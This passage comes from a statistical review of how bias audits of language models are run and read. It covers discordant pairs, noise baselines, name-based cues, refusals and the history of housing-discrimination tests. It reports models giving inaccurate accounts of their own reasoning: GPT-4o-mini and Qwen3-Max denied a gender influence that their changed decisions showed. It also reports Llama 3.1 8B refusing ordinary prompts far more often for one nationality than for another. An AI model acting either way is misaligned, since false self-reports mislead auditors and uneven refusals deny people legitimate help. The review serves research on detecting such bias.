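The evidence on opioids is weaker, as they acknowledge. Of the 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid, 229 were within 10 percentage points but only 170 were within 5. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, so no other group's rate could be more than 5 points higher. In the first part, which used six cases, a difference of 20 points was still possible.

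Across the Q-Pain results, changing the patient's identity altered an answer more often than repeating the prompt with a new seed (the noise floor), by a median of only 0.5 percentage points. This small excess could still come from a much larger effect, because the excess is the square of the effect. A shift of 7 percentage points in the probability of answering yes to every question would be enough to produce it.

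The choice of model and service mattered much more than the patient's identity in this audit. Llama 3.2 3B recommended the high dose for White men in 93% of responses, and Gemma 3 12B did so in 6%. When Young and Matthews ran the same Gemma model through a commercial service at higher numerical precision, it recommended the high dose 25 percentage points more often. The Gemini comparison in their triage audit also mixed two services, which is a good reason to distrust it.

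### One threshold for eleven models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested eleven models on decisions in ten fields, including hiring, lending and sentencing. They varied names and stated demographics, the source of a claim (a JP Morgan analyst or a retail investor's blog), and the framing of a statistic (95% survived or 5% died). Each model received about 100 pairs of each kind. On average, the two decisions differed in 2.2% of demographic pairs, 5.8% of source pairs and 5.0% of framing pairs.

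To set a noise baseline, Basu and Chakraborty made 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, such as "significant" and "substantial". About 5% of the decisions changed. Measuring a baseline this way is better than choosing a threshold by convention, but they apply the same 5% to every model and field, and it can't be right for all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 1.3% of its decisions across all three kinds of swap, so its own baseline is probably far lower. The 5% figure is also imprecise, since 15 changes in 300 pairs would give an interval of 3.1% to 8.1%.

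Taken at face value, the threshold undermines one of the paper's main conclusions, that bias from sources and framing substantially exceeds demographic bias. The average for framing equals the baseline, and the average for sources is barely above it. The large effects are real but limited to finance and hiring. Only three of the 30 combinations of field and swap have an interval entirely above 5%: sources in finance (22.6%), framing in finance (20.4%) and sources in hiring (10.9%).

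They describe a second control that replaces random words in the same part of the text. For each case, they make 20 random edits and count a "win" if the swap changes the decision and the random edits change it less often on average. A win rate above 55% is supposed to confirm that the swap matters. But a case where the swap doesn't change the decision can't be a win, so the win rate can't exceed the discordant-pair rate. Even in finance, where swapping sources changed 22.6% of decisions, the win rate could not have reached 55%. They publish no win rates. A McNemar test of the swap against one random edit per case would have worked, because it ignores cases where neither changes the decision.

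The direction of the demographic changes is unknown. The 2.2% is 24 discordant pairs across all eleven models, the same number as in the running example. They could have split 12 to 12, which would suggest no bias, or 24 to 0, which would give a lower limit of 6.0 for the odds ratio. Publishing the count in each direction would have settled this for the models as a group, but not for any single model, because none had more than five discordant pairs and the exact test needs at least six to reach significance.

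So the low demographic rates don't support the claim that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. Several fields have intervals that extend above 10%. In a separate check with details from real criminal records, GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 7.5% of 200 demographic pairs (4.6% to 12.0%), compared with 2 in 100 on the invented cases.

### When nearly every change favours the woman

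In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) report separately how often decisions change and which gender gains. They wrote dilemmas in Chinese about work, family, education and civic life. In each dilemma, a man and a woman propose different decisions, which serve different values, such as security and independence. One version gives the man the first proposal and the woman the second, and the other version swaps them. A model that changes its decision between versions has therefore sided with the woman both times or with the man both times.

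Seven models each judged 3,600 dilemmas with the two proposals in both orders, giving 7,200 pairs per model. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. Here b is the number of pairs in which the model sided with the woman both times, and c is the number in which it sided with the man both times. The intervals use the log-scale Wald method.

| Model | Discordant-pair rate | b | c | b/c (95% interval) | Net difference (points) |
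|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 9.4% | 668 | 10 | 67 (36 to 125) | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 566 | 13 | 44 (25 to 75) | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.6% | 389 | 14 | 28 (16 to 47) | 5.2 |
| GLM4-9B | 5.7% | 353 | 58 | 6.1 (4.6 to 8.0) | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 450 | 80 | 5.6 (4.4 to 7.1) | 5.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.9% | 551 | 159 | 3.5 (2.9 to 4.1) | 5.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 9.7% | 481 | 218 | 2.2 (1.9 to 2.6) | 3.7 |

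Liu and colleagues conclude that all seven models favour decisions proposed by women, and the counts strongly support this conclusion. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because each scenario appears in four pairs, one for each combination of mild or severe consequences and order. Even if those four results were identical, the interval for Llama3.1-8B would still run from 1.6 to 3.0.

Editing and noise are unlikely to explain the ratios. Both versions contain one man and one woman, so neither is the edited one. Liu and colleagues ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B, three times and got almost identical answers. They did not repeat the other six, but noise would split evenly between the two directions and could only have made the ratios smaller.

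The models ran at temperature 0, which exaggerates the differences between the ratios. GPT-4o-mini has a ratio of 5.6 and Qwen3-Max has a ratio of 28, yet the woman's proposal gains about 5 points in both. Qwen3-14B and Llama3-8B change almost the same share of decisions, but far fewer of the changes in Qwen3-14B cancel each other out.

In the same prompt, Liu and colleagues also asked each model whether gender had influenced its decision. In every pair where the decision changed, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max answered "no influence" at least once. The two Llama models usually reported an indirect influence. An auditor who relied on the models' explanations would have missed the effect in GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Max. The question does not seem to have caused the effect, since Qwen3-Max's discordant-pair rate rose from 5.6% to 7.4% when the researchers removed the question.

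### How far can method explain the differences?

The audits differ in almost every setting that affects the two measures:

| Audit | Temperature | Answer | Pairs per model | Discordant-pair rate | Noise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guevara and colleagues | 0 for ChatGPT | Six possible labels | 419 | 14.3% and 21.5% | None |
| Young and Matthews, triage | 0 | Five levels | 9,346 | 9.9% to 43.8% | Identical blinded text; one model run twice |
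| Young and Matthews, pain | 0.7 | Opioid decision, pain score | 30 to 150 per identity and cue | Close to the noise floor | Same prompt with new seeds |
| Basu and Chakraborty | 0.1 or lower | Two or three options | About 100 | 0% to 5% (demographic) | Synonyms and punctuation, all models together |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | Two options | 7,200 | 5.6% to 9.9% | One model run three times |

Much of the spread in the rates probably comes from these settings. A five-level scale has four boundaries that a rating can cross, while a yes/no decision has one. The cases matter too. Most models would offer an opioid in nearly all the Q-Pain cases, whereas Liu and colleagues wrote dilemmas in which both proposals are reasonable, so many decisions are close. Their swap also gives one proposal to a woman and takes the other away from her, so it probably has a larger effect than changing one patient's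 gender.

Several models appear in more than one audit, and a model's result in one does not reliably predict its result in another. Gemini 3 Flash changed 11.7% of its triage ratings when the gender and name changed, but only 1 of 100 decisions in Basu and Chakraborty's demographic test. Qwen3-14B sided with the woman in 668 of 678 changed decisions about values, but the pain audit found no significant difference for any identity in the same model.

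The pain audit was much smaller than the triage audit, so their different results on whether models treat women worse may not conflict. With 150 pairs and a discordant-pair rate of 10%, a test would reliably detect only net differences of about 7 points or more. An effect the size of DeepSeek's in triage, 4.4 points, would usually go undetected in any single comparison of opioid decisions.

Differences in method can't explain why models in the same audit get different results. DeepSeek and Nemotron rated the same triage cases with the same prompt, at the same temperature and through the same service. One model disadvantaged women, and the other slightly disadvantaged men. A direct comparison of their discordant counts gives a chi-squared statistic of 143, which is too large to attribute to chance.

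The audits that report a direction for racial bias mostly agree that it favours Black people. The few significant differences in the pain audit favoured Black patients. In hiring, the racial biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured Black applicants, as did the two clear gaps in the counts from Gao and colleagues. Relins and colleagues found few effects of any kind in police reports after correction.

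The effects of gender are less consistent. Women gained in all seven models tested on value dilemmas and in every gender bias that Arcuschin and colleagues reported, but lost in two of the five models tested on triage. In the eating-disorder study, the effect of race reversed between women and men. Some published gender effects may also be no larger than the effect of a paraphrase, as Yang and colleagues found when they reanalysed a medical benchmark. None of the audits in the table measured a paraphrase baseline for each model, so many of their discordant pairs could come from ordinary sensitivity to wording.

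## When does an asymmetry show that the model is biased?

In the running example, 18 applications succeeded only under name A and 6 only under name B. An auditor who calls the model biased on this evidence is making three claims at once:

| Claim | Evidence needed besides b and c |
|---|---|
| Editing the text changed the decisions | Independent pairs, or repeated runs if the claim is about one applicant |
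| The attribute changed the decisions | A benign edit for comparison, and several ways of expressing the attribute |
| The change was wrong | A standard for the right decision that does not come from the model |

The exact p-value of 0.023 supports the first claim. The swap changed a name in a text rather than the applicant's identity, so the p-value is not yet evidence about race or gender.

### What else a name carries

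Replacing "Dorothy" with "Tyler" changes the apparent gender of an applicant and also takes several decades off the apparent age. Names also hint at ethnicity and social class. Suppose a model accepts applications at these rates:

| | Names common in richer families | Names common in poorer families |
|---|---|---|
| **White-coded** | 46% | 42% |
| **Black-coded** | 45% | 41% |

An auditor who compares the top left cell with the bottom right one will report a racial gap of 5 percentage points, of which 4 come from class. Adding more names chosen in the same way would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the effect of class. The auditor can separate race from class by choosing names for all four cells, or by stating the same class in both versions. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry* describes how Butler and Broockman used the second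 method in letters to US state legislators. They stated the same party preference in both versions, so that legislators did not need to guess it from the sender's race.

The problem extends beyond names. An auditor has to put gender into words, and "patient gender: female", "Mrs" and a set of changed pronouns are different edits that may have different effects. Yang and colleagues point out that in causal inference, the assumption that all such versions give the same result is called "treatment variation irrelevance". If it fails, the effect of gender on the model has no single value and is ill-defined. They list three remedies from that literature: specify the edit so narrowly that its versions no longer differ, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average over a stated set of versions. The narrowest claim, such as "replacing this name with that one in this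 template lowers approvals", is always well defined but rarely what a regulator wants to know.

### Do labels and names agree?

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four ways of signalling a user's race: a first name, dialect, earlier conversations, and an explicit label such as "User is a Black male". They asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. A single cue pointed in the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

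Those reversals may be smaller than they sound, because some cues had up to a million prompts per task, so even a tiny gap could have a narrow interval. Names usually produced almost no gap. Dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations, more than any other cue. But the dialect test compared a request rewritten in African American English with the original in standard English, so its result also includes the effect of rewriting.

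The cues also differ greatly in strength. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.4% of the time from explicit labels and less than 12% of the time from names. If swapping names changes nothing, it may only be because the model did not connect the name with a race. But dialect shifted OLMo2 7B's advice more than any other model's, even though OLMo2 7B never guessed from dialect that a user was Black.

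Explicit labels also have a weakness. Developers train models to be careful about protected groups, and a label may trigger that care when a name would not. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that most models had a lower net bias score, the share of answers shifting towards a person minus the share shifting away, when names replaced labels. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews expected to find a disparity with names that was hidden with labels, but they found none. All six differences that remained significant after correction within a model came from labels. Even so, the results with labels and names were not clearly different. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than White men's with labels and 0.140 points higher with names, though only the difference with labels was significant.

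Using several names per group can show whether an effect comes from one odd name, as it seemed to with Greg Baker in that audit, but not whether it comes from race or from something else the names share. Tonneau and colleagues used three lists of 200 names with little overlap, and the changes in the models' answers correlated at about 0.99 between lists. The changes for Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99, so most of the agreement between lists probably comes from adding a name at all, and it gives only limited support to name-based audits. Names are also unsuitable for testing some attributes. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) notes that they can hint at age and socio-economic status but don't signal either consistently.

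### When the groups should get different answers

A 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain should usually get a pregnancy test and a man should not, so a model that treated them identically would be making a mistake. Young and Matthews excluded obstetric cases from their triage audit and left another 22 sex-linked cases out of the paired analysis. Bellibatlu and colleagues go further by listing in advance, for each combination of attribute and task, which direction of difference a clinician could defend. Auditors need to write this list before they see the results, because afterwards they can find a medical excuse for almost any difference.

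Chest pain is a harder case. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated women with chest pain less urgent, which could be defended on the grounds that heart attacks are more common in men of the same age. Testing that defence requires data on what happened to the patients. Young and Matthews compared the triage ratings with actual hospital admissions and found that DeepSeek's ratings were about equally well calibrated for men and women, with a gap of 0.013. So a model can be about equally well calibrated for both groups and still rate the same patient differently when the patient's gender is swapped. We can't tell from the admissions data which rating was right, because human doctors decided whom to admit and may have had the same bias.

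A reference answer also shows who was harmed. If a model offers an opioid to a Black man and refuses it to a White man with the same pain, either the White man got too little treatment or the Black man got too much. The count b is the same either way. In the 50 Q-Pain cases, a clinical expert's answer is always to offer the opioid, so by that standard the White man got too little treatment.

Some decisions have more than one acceptable answer. For these, Bellibatlu and colleagues propose counting the pairs in which the two decisions differ but are both clinically acceptable. This count would separate sensitivity to the patient's identity from medical error. Their software includes the measure, but they have not yet reported results from it.

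### When the swap changes the sentence

HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test sentences for hate-speech detectors, contains many sentences that differ only in the group they mention. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found that 421 of its templates exist for all seven groups with the same correct label. Another 132 exist only for some groups, including 81 with slurs that a group has reclaimed and 30 with slurs that have an innocent second meaning. Putting another group into one of these 132 would produce a different statement or nonsense, so there is no valid pair to compare.

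Mixing the two kinds of template exaggerates the bias. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On the shared templates, its false-alarm rate for Black people was only 3.6 points higher (interval 0.2 to 7.8). Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. Those errors still censor people who use such words about themselves, but they don't show that the model judges the same sentence differently depending on the group it mentions.

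A gap for women remained after this control. On the 325 shared hateful templates, Hy4 Preview missed sentences about women 8.3 points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the version about trans people as hate speech. It also missed "Women are just so sickening", which can't be read as personal in the way that "women like you" arguably can.

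Wang and Song also compared the models' stated reasons. In 22 of 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, its stated reason was that the statement was personal or did not target a group, while its reason for at least one other group's version was protected status. A human moderator would read these reasons, but they may not be what caused the decisions.

HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but when the definition was added to the prompt, Hy4's gap for women only fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition does not list immigration status, although the benchmark labels attacks on immigrants as hateful. With the definition in the prompt, Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its output for 13 new misses gave the reason that immigrants were not on the list. Those 13 decisions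 are mistakes according to the benchmark's labels but arguably correct under its definition.

### What agreement hides

The running example has 556 applications that the model rejected under both names, and b and c would be the same even if 300 of those applicants were well qualified. In the pain audit, Llama 3.2 3B showed no significant difference between patients, but only 5% of its answers matched the expert's, mostly because it nearly always chose the high opioid dose. Young and Matthews point out that a higher dose may suit some of these patients, but comparing answers across identities can't show whether it does.

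A rule that applies to everyone can also harm one group more than another. If a screening model rejects anyone with a two-year career gap, it will reject more women than men. Changing "Mr" to "Ms" on a résumé won't change the model's decision, so a paired test will miss this harm. *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey* (Ross, 2002) notes the same limit in tests that send matched people to landlords. Finding this harm requires data on real applicants.

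Open-ended text has to be scored before any pairs can be counted as discordant, and the choice of scoring method can determine the result. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about living or working with Americans and North Koreans who had mental health conditions. One word list scored the answers about North Koreans as 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans, while another gave a ratio of 0.79 for the same 297 answers. A yes/no score based on these lists would also depend on which list was used.

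### When the model refuses one version

Kashif and colleagues focused mainly on the responses that audits discard. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 matching prompts about Americans. In a second set, about what help people should get, it refused 58 prompts about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. A paired audit that required answers to both prompts in a pair would have kept at most 17 of the 60 pairs in the first set and at most two in the second.

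Dropping such pairs can reverse the result. Suppose the running example began with 1,050 applications, and the model refused to assess 50 of them under name A:

| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepted** | 420 | 18 |
| **A rejected** | 6 | 556 |
| **A refused** | 30 | 20 |

An auditor who drops the refusals gets b = 18 and c = 6, which give an odds ratio of 3.0 and a net difference of 1.2 points in favour of A. If a refusal counts as no interview, the 30 applications that were refused under A but succeeded under B belong in c. Then c is 36, the odds ratio is 0.5 and the net difference is 1.7 points in favour of B. The asymptotic McNemar statistic is 6.0 in both cases, so the two analyses give opposite directions of bias with the same p-value of 0.014.

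If a person reviews the refused applications instead, the advantage depends on that person's decisions. Accepting all 50 would give A an advantage of 3.0 points, and rejecting all 50 would give B an advantage of 1.7 points. An auditor who doesn't know what happens to refusals should report the full range, along with the number of refusals under each name.

Kashif and colleagues also recommend reporting refusal rates by group as a separate outcome. Most of the scoring methods that could tell answers apart scored a polite refusal as harmless, which made the group with more refusals look better treated. The measured refusal rates also depend on details of the filter used to detect refusals. Their first version searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and missed 20 refusals with a curly one, which lowered the ratio of refusal rates in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

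All the refusals in that study came from one model, and refusal rates vary widely among other models. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of models that describe people in images, found that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people, while four of the six models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. In the pain audit, only 70 of 58,080 answers were unusable, and a permutation test found no link between unusable answers and the patient's identity. With so few unusable answers, the test could have detected only a large imbalance, but there were too few to change the main results much.

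### Gross and net discrimination in human tests

Economists argued about how to read discordant pairs long before anyone tested a language model. In a paired housing test, a White tester and a minority tester with similar incomes and families ask about the same advertised home. Ross defines the gross measure as the share of tests that favour the White tester, which is b/n. The net measure subtracts the share that favour the minority tester, giving (b − c)/n. A large US study in 1989 recorded whether agents said that the advertised home was available. The last two columns are calculated from the published gross and net figures:

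| Testers and market | Gross | Net (points) | Minority tester favoured | b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White, rental | 17.2% | 5.5 | 11.7% | 1.5 |
| Hispanic and White, rental | 15.5% | 8.4 | 7.1% | 2.2 |
| Black and White, sales | 11.1% | 5.5 | 5.6% | 2.0 |
| Hispanic and White, sales | 9.5% | 4.2 | 5.3% | 1.8 |

Black renters appear to have faced the most discrimination by the gross measure, but Hispanic renters do by the net measure. Some economists instead use "gross" for the discordant-pair rate, (b + c)/n.

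The case for the net measure is that two visits are never identical. The National Research Council's *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (2002), the report of a workshop on these tests, notes that the testers may meet different agents or that someone may rent the home between the two visits. If the order of visits is random, such accidents should hurt both testers equally often and cancel out. Oh and Yinger report a net result in which the share of tests where agents showed more houses to the White buyer was 9 percentage points higher than the share where they showed more to the Black buyer.

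The argument against the net measure is that agents sometimes turn White testers away because of their race, for example by not showing them a home in a minority neighbourhood. Subtracting those tests lets discrimination against one group hide discrimination against the other. Ross therefore considers the gross measure likely to be too high and the net measure sometimes too low, and describes work by Ondrich and colleagues that estimates upper and lower bounds instead.

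Ross also describes a "sandwich test", which adds a second White tester. The auditor takes the rate at which a White tester does better than the minority tester and subtracts the rate at which one White tester does better than the other. This is close to measuring an instability floor, but it doesn't recover the net difference when decisions are random. If the chances of success are 40% for White testers and 30% for minority testers, the two rates are 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% and 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%. The sandwich test then gives a difference of 4 points, when the actual difference in chances is 10.

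Heckman and Siegelman raised a deeper objection in 1993. According to Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, they showed that tests can find discrimination where there is none, in either direction, if qualities the auditor doesn't control vary more in one group. Suppose these qualities have the same average in both groups but twice the standard deviation in group A. If weak résumés put the average applicant below the hiring bar by one of group A's standard deviations, 16% of group A and 2% of group B will clear it. If strong résumés put the average applicant the same distance above the bar, 84% of group A and 98% of group B will clear it. Which group appears to face discrimination therefore depends on how strong the auditor made the résumés. Neumark's correction uses applications that vary in quality to estimate and remove this effect.

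### What changes when the auditor can rerun the decision

Participants in the National Research Council workshop thought that the gross measure, b/n, would be correct if both visits were identical, but the researchers running the tests said they could not make them identical. An auditor can meet this condition with a deterministic model, so b/n is then exactly the share of cases where the edit made version A succeed and version B fail.

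For a model that samples its answers, the auditor can use the repeated runs described earlier to estimate each version's chance of success. Suppose the true chances are these:

| Effect of the name | Applications | Chance under A | Chance under B | Expected b | Expected c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 50% | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| Favours A | 150 | 60% | 40% | 54 | 24 |
| Favours B | 50 | 40% | 60% | 8 | 18 |
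| **Total** | 1,000 | | | 262 | 242 |

With one run per version, the gross measure is 26.2% and the net difference is 2.0 points. The model's preference for A actually accounts for 30 acceptances (3.0 points), and its preference for B accounts for 10 (1.0 point). Neither measure gives these two figures, but repeated runs can recover both.

With 100 runs per version, the standard error of the gap between versions for one application is about 7 percentage points, so adding up all the positive gaps would count a lot of noise as preference for A. The auditor can avoid this by using half of the runs to sort applications by whether the model seems to favour A or B, and the other half to measure the gaps.

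Rerunning also makes it easy to test Heckman and Siegelman's concern by using weak, borderline and strong versions of each application. It also makes practical a proposal the economist Charles Manski made at the workshop, to measure discrimination by how much better qualified a minority household would have to appear. An auditor of a lending model could raise the income on the version B application until its approval rate matched version A's, and report the increase in dollars. Temperature would not change this figure for a model that answers with a single sampled word, because it scales the effects of the name and the income on the log-odds equally.
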